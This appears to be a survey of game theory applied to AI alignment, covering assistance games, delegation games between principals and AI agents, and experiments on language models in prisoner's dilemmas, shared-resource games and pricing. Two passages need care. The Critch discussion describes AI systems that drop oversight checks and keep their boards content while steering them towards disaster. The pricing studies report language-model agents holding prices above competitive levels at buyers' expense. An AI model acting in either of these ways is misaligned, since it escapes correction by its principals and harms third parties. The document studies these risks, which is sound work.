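| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

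On the summaries, Best-of-Nash roughly matched the base model after direct preference optimisation. These gains combine the effects of using the equilibrium and of choosing among 64 responses instead of taking the first. With 100 prompts per dataset, the differences between the two Nash methods are too small to mean much.

In theory, even a small average error in the preference model can matter. Suppose the base model gives ten responses with equal probability and the preference model's typical error is 0.04. The error could then be 0.28 on a single pair and zero on the others. If that pair includes the apparent winner, the true winner may be a different response. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can then prevent some rival from winning about 57% of the time.

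In general, the unavoidable loss is proportional to the typical error divided by the base model's probability for its rarest response. For reward-based selection, the lowest possible loss grows only with the square root of a similar quantity, which depends on how well the base model covers one target policy rather than every possible rival. A preference model can represent cycles because it scores each pair separately, but this also means it can be wrong about more pairs.

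## Games between people and the AI agents that act for them

In Nash learning from human feedback, the players are policies, and the people who supply the comparisons are not players. Other models include the person as a player, and the simplest of these has one person and one AI.

### One person and one assistant

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff is. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. The payoff depends on a parameter θ, which the person observes at the start and the robot doesn't, although both know how likely each value is. In every round, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's payoff, which doesn't require it to adopt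 the person's tastes. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

In their example, a person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

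Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ is below one half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this as a request for both, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint policy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

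This is a common-payoff game, so the best joint policy is both Pareto optimal and a Nash equilibrium. Its expected payoff is about 69.3.

The game has worse equilibria too. Suppose the robot takes two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. A person who wants paperclips then makes two staples, so the robot's interpretation is correct and neither gains by changing strategy alone. But the two items the person makes are the wrong kind, so the expected payoff falls to about 68.3.

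The loss can be larger if the person only sends a message and makes nothing. If the person sends honest messages and the robot believes them, the robot's output is worth 67.8 on average. But if the robot ignores messages, the person has no reason to choose them carefully and may send them at random, in which case the robot does best to keep ignoring them. It then always makes 50 of each, which is worth 50.

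Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to later work. Their best joint policy is the best the person and robot could do if they agreed on a policy before the person learned θ. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) suggests that robots should take account of the focal points people tend to settle on. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies games in which the pair can reach the best equilibrium after one round of reasoning. In that round, the person considers how the robot will interpret each action, and the robot allows for this. One round is enough if the person can signal any goal without losing reward, but not in general.

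### Learning to cooperate

The best joint policy is also hard to compute. When several team members each have private information, the known methods take doubly exponential time in the worst case. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information, so the pair can base their choices on the state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. The problem is still intractable in general. *AssistanceZero* (2025) aims at approximate solutions for games with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ.

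A person and an assistant could also learn to cooperate by playing repeatedly. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the person's preference changes from round to round, in an order fixed beforehand. The assistant sees only the person's action and the resulting payoff. The person's algorithm plans for both of them and rarely changes the plan, while the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly after each change. Over many rounds, their average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned.

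The 63% figure comes from diminishing returns. Each signal the assistant learns to answer serves some of the person's possible preferences, and the more signals it already answers, the less another one adds. For many problems of this kind, fast algorithms can guarantee 63% of the best result and no more. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee more here, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. So even a person and an assistant with identical interests may have no practical way to guarantee an efficient outcome.

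### When the AI's payoff differs

If the AI's payoff differs from the person's, the best policy for the person may no longer be an equilibrium. In the version with messages, for example, each paperclip might be worth 0.5 more to the robot than to the person. If the person honestly asks for staples whenever θ is below 4/9, the robot expects θ to be 2/9 on average. It then values 90 staples at 70 and a mix of 50 paperclips and 50 staples at 75, so it makes 50 of each.

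In the most informative equilibrium, the person can only tell the robot whether θ is above or below 5/9. The robot makes 90 paperclips if θ is above 5/9, and 50 paperclips and 50 staples if it is below. It never makes 90 staples, even for a person who has no use for paperclips. The person's expected payoff falls from 67.8 to 58.9, and the robot's is 92.8.

This equilibrium is also inefficient. Suppose the robot made 90 staples when θ is below 0.31, 50 of each when it is between 0.31 and 0.44, and 90 paperclips otherwise. The person's expected payoff would be 66.4 and the robot's 94.8, both higher than in the equilibrium. But a person with a θ of 0.4 would then ask for staples, and the robot would have reason to make paperclips whenever it received a request for both.

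Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their model with the economics of employers and employees, where misalignment arises because employees have desires of their own. They argue that in AI it arises only because the designer can't fully describe the right payoff; otherwise the designer could program it in. That is true of a robot whose goal someone writes down, but it is much less clear for a language model, because training one on the right payoff may still produce a system that pursues something else.

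The standard model also assumes that people maximise expected utility, but they may not. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) gives people and AI systems separate payoffs and assumes that the AI systems maximise expected utility while the people follow prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually weigh gains, losses and probabilities.

### Two passengers and two cars

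When several people each have an agent, the agents also have to deal with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this as two games with the same strategies. The agents choose the strategies and have their own payoffs, while the people they act for, called principals, can only watch and receive theirs.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a road along the beachfront. Each car gets 6 for taking the autobahn and 2 for taking the beachfront road. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have different preferences.

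| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The autobahn is the dominant choice for both cars, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it. Both passengers would be better off if Car 1 took the beachfront, which would give each of them their highest possible payoff.

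Two failures contribute to this. Car 1 doesn't act on its passenger's preferences, which is a problem of control. The cars also fail to cooperate. If they tossed a coin to decide which one takes the autobahn alone, each would have an expected payoff of 4 instead of 3.

Fixing control alone would help but wouldn't guarantee the best result. If each car had exactly its passenger's payoffs, the passengers' favourite outcome would be an equilibrium. But the reverse, with Car 1 on the autobahn and Car 2 on the beachfront, would also be an equilibrium, because neither car could gain by changing roads alone. That outcome gives each passenger a payoff of 3.

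### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment, which concerns what the players prefer, and capability, which concerns how well they play. This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Since the same preferences can have many different utility functions, each function is first put on a standard scale by subtracting a central value and dividing by a measure of its size. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two results, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0. In one worked calculation, Car 1 scores 1/3 and Car 2 scores 5/6.
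- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to a best response, on a scale from its worst possible response to its best. Against a car on the autobahn, the autobahn pays 3 and the beachfront 2. A car that picks the autobahn 90% of the time gets 2.9 and scores 0.9.
- **Collective alignment** measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that maximises their total payoff. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. The two cars score 1/3.
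- **Collective capability** measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible welfare the agents manage to close, with an allowance for individual errors. (The idea comes from the price of anarchy.) The cars' total payoff is 6 in equilibrium and 8 at best, so cars that reliably reached 7 would score 0.5.

Any value of one measure is compatible with any values of the other three, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. For example, if the cars cooperated perfectly, their total would be 8 whichever car took the beachfront. The passengers' total would be 10 if Car 1 took it and 6 if Car 2 did, but the cars' own payoffs give them no reason to prefer the outcome that is better for the passengers.

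### Perfect control with a bad result

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control of every agent can still lead to almost the worst possible loss. Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each principal 0.99 and mutual defection gives each 0.01. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. When each agent has its principal's preferences and always chooses a best response, both defect, so average welfare is 0.98 below its maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. By changing the payoffs, we can bring this loss as close to 1 as we like.

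Adding nearly perfect collective alignment doesn't prevent a bad equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they agree almost completely about which outcomes are good. But if either names more than 2, the other does best by naming one less, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. In a version of this game, as the number of actions grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss in equilibrium approaches the full range of payoffs.

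Small errors can also be harmful when several agents make them. For any error rate, there is a game that has an ideal equilibrium but also has an approximate equilibrium, with errors of that size, that is close to the worst possible outcome.

If the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and have perfect individual and collective capability, the result is Pareto optimal for the principals but may not maximise their welfare. Perfect alignment means that each agent has the same preferences as its principal, but their payoffs can still be on different scales. Because the agents maximise the sum of their own payoffs, if one agent's payoffs are on a scale 1,000 times larger than its principal's, that principal's interests count for 1,000 times as much.

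### A bound on the principals' loss

Sourbut and colleagues combine these failures into an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below its maximum:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from poor individual alignment, IAᵢ. There are n principals, mᵢ is the size of principal i's utility function and K depends on how we measure distance. The second term is the loss from poor play. Here w* is the agents' highest possible average payoff, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, wₑ is their average in the worst approximate equilibrium given their individual errors, and CC is their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. The last term, R, accounts for differences in this conversion rate between principals. With a suitable r, R is zero if the rates are all equal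 or if the agents have identical preferences.

For the two cars in equilibrium, the first term is 2.33 and the other two are 0.67 each if r is 2/3, so the loss is at most 3.67. The actual loss is 2.5, since the passengers average 2.5 instead of 5. But even the worst outcome in the table has a loss of only 3.5, so the bound excludes none of the table's outcomes. It is more useful for identifying which failures can hurt the principals than for predicting how much they will lose.

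Another bound, which depends on collective alignment, limits how far the best possible welfare can fall below the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome. For the cars, the ideal average is 6 and the best possible average is 4. The gap of 2 exactly equals the bound.

Sourbut and colleagues tested the bounds on random games. In one experiment they set three measures to 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games for each value, each with about ten outcomes. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Sourbut and colleagues judge that alignment mattered more than capability in this experiment because coordination is easy in small games. In games with up to 1,000 outcomes, the general pattern held but the bounds were looser.

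These experiments test the mathematics, not AI systems. To apply the measures to AI systems, somebody would first have to estimate them, and a second set of experiments suggests that alignment is easier to estimate than capability. With enough examples of how an agent and its principal value outcomes, we can compare their preferences directly. To measure capability, we also have to know what the agents could have achieved, which we may never see if they always play equally well. We would also need to observe the agents both alone and together. The model assumes that each principal has one agent and never acts directly.

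### Equilibrium in values instead of payoffs

Principals may care about how a whole interaction goes, not only about their own reward. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) replaces payoffs with a measure of how well a path of play serves some value. Each step of the path gets a score from −1 to 1, and the alignment of a set of strategies is the average score over many paths. In an alignment equilibrium, no agent can raise its own alignment by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies has Pareto optimal alignment if no other set raises one agent's alignment without lowering another's.

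Montes and Sierra apply this to a prisoner's dilemma that pays each agent 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets 0. They sample 10,000 paths for each pair of strategies, with two agents, Alpha and Beta, playing ten rounds in each path. An agent that values personal gain scores a round −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 when it receives 0, 3, 6 or 9 respectively. An agent that values equality gives a score of 1 if both have accumulated the same amount, and the score falls to −1 if one has everything.

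They consider two sets of strategies. In one, both agents cooperate with fixed probabilities. In the other, only Beta does, while Alpha starts at random and then follows one of three rules: copy Beta's last move (tit-for-tat), cooperate unless both just defected (mostly cooperate), or defect unless both just cooperated (mostly defect). They report these equilibria:

| Alpha prizes | Beta prizes | Fixed probabilities | Pareto optimal? | Alpha follows a rule | Pareto optimal? |
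|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | Both always defect | No | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect; Beta always defects | No |
| Gain | Equality | Both always defect | No | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect; Beta always defects | No |
| Equality | Gain | Both always defect | No | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate; Beta always cooperates | Yes |
| Equality | Equality | Any equal probabilities | Some | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate; Beta always cooperates | Yes |

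The results for two agents that seek gain are as expected, because the score for gain is a linear function of the payoff, so the agents are still playing a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that value equality have many equilibria with fixed probabilities, since each scores best by matching the other. The Pareto optimal ones are those in which both always cooperate or both always defect. Mutual defection is included because this measure rates equally low payoffs as highly as equally high ones, which seems a weakness of judging an outcome by one value at a time.

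Montes and Sierra's results for Alpha's rules need some correction. They list every rule that is equally good for Alpha, but Beta would gain by switching under some of them. For example, if Alpha plays tit-for-tat, a gain-seeking Beta averages 3.3 per round by always defecting and could get 5.7 by always cooperating. They also miss an equilibrium. When Alpha prizes equality, "Alpha mostly defects, Beta always defects" still meets their definition of an equilibrium but isn't Pareto optimal. Giving an agent a concern for equality therefore makes cooperation possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it.

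Montes and Sierra leave open when an alignment equilibrium exists. If the number of rounds is fixed and the agents may choose at random among complete plans of play, Nash's theorem seems to guarantee one, because there are finitely many plans and alignment is an expected score, which behaves like an ordinary payoff. The theorem doesn't cover restricted sets of strategies like the two above.

### Is it enough to align each AI with its own user?

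Andrew Critch, who proposed the policy for a robot with two owners, thinks that aligning each AI with its own user isn't enough. In one of his scenarios, companies hand their management to AI systems. At first each system regularly checks with its board that it is doing what the board wants. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the system to skip them. The system warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to keep the checks, but the boards never reach an agreement. Over time the companies trade mostly with each other and use up resources that people need to survive.

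The boards are in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and each system does what its own board tells it. Critch adds that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small imperfections can compound over many decisions. For example, a system that keeps 99.99% of its alignment at each of a million steps would have almost none left at the end.

Critics reply that the systems in this story are badly misaligned. An assistant that keeps its board content while leading it towards disaster is a standard example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. A well-aligned system would explain the danger and look for a way out, which could include proposing treaties, helping to verify them and designing agents that cooperate better. Critics also point out that a handful of governments control most of the relevant resources. If their AI advisers honestly told them that everyone was about to die, those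 governments would have the motive and the power to stop the race.

The lemma about perfectly controlled agents appears to support Critch, but it assumes a fixed game. The critics expect capable agents to change the game, for example through binding commitments. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, they expect good individual alignment and capability to produce collective capability. The definitions allow this but don't guarantee it, so the model can't show who is right.

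It may not always happen. An honest adviser can tell its principal that both sides would gain from a treaty, but it can't make the other side sign or prove that the other side will comply. Agents with private information may fail to agree even when a deal would benefit both, as in the sale that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. Events may also move too fast for people to intervene. In one scenario from the debate, military AI systems make hair-trigger commitments that they sincerely recommend to their governments, and these start a war before anyone can stop it. Critics answer that systems competent enough for such a role should be able to forecast the danger. That is plausible, but a government might judge a system's bargaining skill by its success at other tasks, and so overestimate it.

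People may also have a reason to send a misaligned agent. In chicken, where both drivers get 6 if they swerve, an owner who visibly sends an agent that always drives on gets 7 against an agent that swerves to avoid a crash. If both owners do this, the agents crash. Economists call this use of an agent strategic delegation, and Sourbut and colleagues leave it out of their model. A technique that lets owners give their agents exactly the preferences they choose would make strategic delegation easier.

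Much of the dispute is about where researchers should spend their time. Critch expects companies to work hard on making AI systems do what their owners want, because they profit from it. He therefore thinks an additional researcher can do more good by working on bargaining and cooperation. His critics expect companies to stop too early, since a misaligned system may still satisfy customers if it looks good in every audit. They add that AI systems could later help with research on cooperation, but could be trusted to do so only if they were aligned.

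## How people and language models play, compared with the two concepts

Experiments can measure how close agents' play comes to equilibrium and to efficiency, which partly determines how well the agents serve their principals. In the simplest test, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the dominant strategy, so neither player cooperates in the Nash equilibrium. Yet people cooperate about 37% of the time on average, according to meta-analyses cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

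In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied the money at stake across eight games. About 160 students and 160 online workers played all eight without learning their partners' choices between games, and another 1,609 workers played one game each. Cooperation ranged from 28% to 49% among the students and from 40% to 64% among the workers. The most robust pattern was that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection.

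The share of that extra money people earned roughly measures how close they came to efficiency. It is 0% in equilibrium and 100% if everyone cooperates. The table compares the games with the highest and lowest cooperation and assumes players were paired at random.

| | Workers, one game each | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 500 each | 500 each |
| Both defect | 200 each | 400 each |
| Only one defects | 600 for the defector, 20 for the other | 800 for the defector, 40 for the other |
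| Cooperation rate | 64% | 28% |
| Average payoff | 374 | 416 |
| Share of the possible gain | 58% | 16% |

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play pairs of games once each. The two games in each pair had different payoffs, and people behaved much as the equilibrium predicts in one but not in the other.

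One pair of experiments used the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each claim between 180 and 300 cents and both receive the lower claim. The person who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the other loses the same amount. This amount was 180 cents in one version and 5 cents in the other. In both versions, the only equilibrium is for both people to claim 180. About 80% of people did so when the bonus was large. When it was small, about 80% claimed 300, the claim furthest from equilibrium. The efficient outcome is for both people to claim 300.

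Another set of games was based on matching pennies, with these payoffs in cents:

| | Column picks left | Column picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Row picks bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Goeree and Holt changed only Row's payoff in the top left cell, from 80 to 320 or 44. As in the fare game, a player's equilibrium mixture depends on the other player's payoffs, so in equilibrium Row picks top half the time in every version. In the experiment, 48% of Row players picked top when the payoff was 80, 96% when it was 320 and 8% when it was 44.

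### Altruism, errors and experience

One reply is that these payoffs are sums of money, while the theory is about utility. Suppose both players in the workers' game above value their partner's money at 30% of their own. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 500 + 150 = 650, and defecting 600 + 6 = 606. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 200 and defecting 260. The game is then a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. *Facing the Grim Truth* adds that beliefs about others and attitudes to risk make it hard to call any choice in these experiments a mistake.

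This reply can explain almost anything if we choose the utilities after seeing how people played, but the matching pennies games limit how far it can go. If Column players valued Row's money at about 14% of their own, Row would pick top nearly all the time in the equilibrium of the 320 version, as people did. With the same weight, Row would pick top 47% of the time in the equilibrium of the 44 version, but only 8% of Row players did.

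A second reply is that people make errors, and make fewer of them when errors are expensive. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its usual form, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × the action's expected payoff),

where the expected payoffs take account of the other players' errors too. If λ is zero, everyone chooses at random. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

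This fits the traveller's dilemma well. If the other person claims 300, claiming 299 instead of 300 gains 179 cents with the large bonus but only 4 cents with the small one, so people have little reason to start undercutting when the bonus is small. In matching pennies, it predicts the direction of the change correctly but not its size. With λ at 0.05, it predicts that Row picks top 82% of the time in the 320 version and 36% in the 44 version. No value of λ gives more than about 85% in the 320 version or less than about 35% in the 44 version.

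Errors can't fully explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma either. Defecting always earns more money, so a quantal response equilibrium based on money never has more than 50% cooperation. The workers cooperated 64% of the time, so they must have cared about something besides money or misunderstood the game.

The third reply is that people need practice. Monica Capra and colleagues had people play the traveller's dilemma ten times. Claims fell towards the equilibrium when the penalty was large, but stayed near the maximum when the penalty was small. Practice therefore makes the Nash prediction more accurate in some games but not in others.

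### People in repeated games

Repetition allows cooperation in equilibrium if the chance of another round is high enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants, most of whom played several repeated games in a row. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round:

| | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
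|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation can't be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation isn't risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

As people gain experience, they move towards defection when it is the only equilibrium. When there is also an efficient equilibrium, about half still start by defecting, so players will not necessarily find the best equilibrium.

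Risk dominance is a somewhat better predictor. Here it means that permanent retaliation earns at least as much as constant defection against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires at least a 60% chance of another round, compared with 50% for an equilibrium.

If players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all know which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation in every round, whatever the payoffs. But *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports a meta-analysis in which the details of the game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start. The prediction is more accurate at the end, when cooperation typically collapses.

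### Language models in repeated games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023), an early study of language models, found that GPT-4 rarely forgave a single defection and didn't respond to the chance of another round, which strongly affects how people play.

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten were games of cooperation, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the number of rounds, so the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma was constant defection. Three models illustrate the range:

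| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| After the other player cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the other player defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| In the final round | 56.9% | 0% | below 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano came closest to equilibrium, and two copies of it would earn little more than 1 each per round when they could each earn 3. Gemini 3 Pro followed the equilibrium only in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperated even in the last round, when people cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time.

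The overall rates aren't strictly comparable. The larger models faced only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, with one trial per combination, whereas the smaller ones also played each other. A model that answers defection with defection will look less cooperative if it meets more defectors. The rates also change quickly between versions. They fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the rates for the tested models are a poor guide to how their replacements will play.

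In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had most of their 234 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Cooperation was risk dominant, but without chat people cooperated in only 49% of rounds. When they could chat with the model before the first round, they cooperated in 84%. The chat wasn't binding, so mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but chatting evidently helped people reach the cooperative one. GPT-5.2 also made cooperation easy, since it nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, though this gap had largely faded by the later games.

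### Whose payoffs are in the prompt?

People in these experiments keep the money they win, whereas a language model is only told that it gets points, and nobody knows whether it values them in any sense that matters for the theory. When Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in the last round, it may be following a norm from its training, misjudging the game, or doing what it infers the user wants, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

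Textbooks and websites discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length, so models' training data includes the game and its standard answers. Affonso labelled the actions with random letters instead of names, which removes one clue, but a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. Running the same prompt many times measures how much one model's answers vary, but it doesn't solve this problem and isn't equivalent to testing many independent people.

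Small details of an experiment's design can change what the theory predicts. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found cooperation rates of about 89% to 95% through the fifteenth round of a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody had told the models when the game would end, so conditional cooperation could have been an equilibrium rather than a departure from one.

A model's average behavior can also resemble people's for different reasons. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with five open models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. People cooperated more when they kept the same partner, as the theory of repeated games suggests. The models as a group cooperated somewhat less.

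These experiments are therefore better evidence of how a particular model behaves under a particular prompt than of its preferences or reasoning ability. That evidence may be enough for someone about to deploy that model with that prompt.

### Shared resources

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which several agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a shared resource, such as a fishery. Only the strongest models of the time ever sustained the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54%. Communication between the agents was important for sustaining it.

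In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each run uses five copies of one model. One version of the prompt adds that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount, which directs the model's attention to what happens if all the copies make the same choice.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) tested newer models in related games, again in groups of copies. These are some of the average payoffs:

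| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy of the commons | 1.12 | 1.15 | 2.05 |
| Public goods | 5.15 | 5.59 | 5.38 |
| Weakest link | 0.62 | 5.00 | 2.44 |

In the commons game, the GPT-5.2 copies' average payoff was at least 0.93 below the best possible average, because it would have been 0.93 higher if they had played as the Llama copies did. Claude Opus 4.6 did little better than GPT-5.2 in the commons, but it got 5 every time in the weakest-link game, a stag hunt for many players. Ranking these models from least to most cooperative would be misleading, because the order depends on the game.

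### Prices that are efficient for the sellers

In all these games, more cooperation is better for everyone whose payoff appears in the results. Markets differ because they also affect buyers, who aren't players. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for rival sellers over 300 periods. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit and saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales. The agents could communicate only through prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. In the one-period game, the Nash price is 1.47 and the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit is 1.92.

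GPT-4 set prices above the Nash level with each of two prompts, in 21 runs per prompt. The first prompt told it not to undermine profitability and brought profits close to the maximum. The second mentioned that lower prices sell more and led to an average price of 1.69. In 21 runs with the first prompt in February 2026, GPT-5.2 set an average price of 1.79, and the sellers got 43% of the possible increase in profit.

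The demand formula in the experiment also lets us calculate how much surplus buyers lose. Their surplus is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Both sellers charge | Profit per seller | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash) | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.92 (highest joint profit) | 33.8 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

For the sellers, moving from the first row to the second is a Pareto improvement, like moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The sellers gain about 23 in total, but the buyers lose about 39.

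If only prices can change, the high price remains Pareto optimal when buyers are counted, because any other prices would lower at least one seller's profit. The Nash price becomes Pareto optimal too. Neither seller can earn 22.3 unless the other charges at least 1.47, so any change that leaves both sellers at least as well off must raise a price, which hurts the buyers. The Pareto test therefore doesn't rank one row above the other. If payments are also possible, the high price is no longer Pareto optimal, because buyers could pay the sellers 30 per period to return to 1.47 and both sides would gain. In practice thousands of buyers could hardly arrange this, so they rely on competition between sellers and on laws against price-fixing. These laws generally apply only when sellers have an agreement, and the agents had none.

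High prices can be an equilibrium when sellers meet repeatedly, and some of the agents' behaviour fits that explanation. They tended to answer price cuts with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. But telling the agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed the average price (1.685 instead of 1.689), although impatience should make high prices harder to sustain.

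How a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as the prompt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the Nash price is close to cost. Agents that set a price every period and saw the full history of rival prices could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of past results, and chose every 25 periods how likely they were to charge each price, moved towards the Nash price when they played each other.

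In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a market and tested the cheapest models from four developers, running each mix 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, they earned 79% of the possible gain over Nash profits with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% with DeepSeek's model. In mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices, but Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more.

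GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected in Affonso's games, captured none of the gain. Its prices drifted above the level that maximises the sellers' joint profit rather than falling to the Nash level. If all the sellers had cut their prices to the joint-profit-maximising level, both the buyers and the sellers as a group would have been better off.
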